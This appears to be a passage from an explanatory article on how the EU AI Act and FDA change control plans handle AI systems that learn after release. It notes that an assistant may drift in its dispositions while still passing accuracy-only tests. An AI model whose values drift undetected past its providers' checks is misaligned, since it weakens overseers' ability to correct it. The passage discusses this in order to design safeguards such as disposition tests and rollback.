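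The Act also requires providers of such systems to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The assistant's training on suppliers' silence is a similar loop. Providers must monitor their systems after release and keep records. If a system no longer complies, they must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but doesn't prescribe rollback. Returning to a version covered by the original assessment should be easier to justify than releasing a hurried repair, especially if the provider described the rollback procedure in advance.

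Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed that the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, providers are still preparing for these rules in late 2026.

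The United States already uses a comparable arrangement for medical devices. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Plans are voluntary, and a significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

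Both systems accept learning after release if the provider can specify the limits of that learning beforehand. This is feasible for a program that reads X-rays, where the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as accuracy stays above a set level. It is much harder for a general assistant that learns from whatever its customers write. If the plan's tests measure only accuracy, a system can also pass them while its dispositions drift. Before the system starts to learn, a provider who wants the plan to guard against value drift has to include disposition tests, the trigger for restoring an earlier version, and which version to restore.
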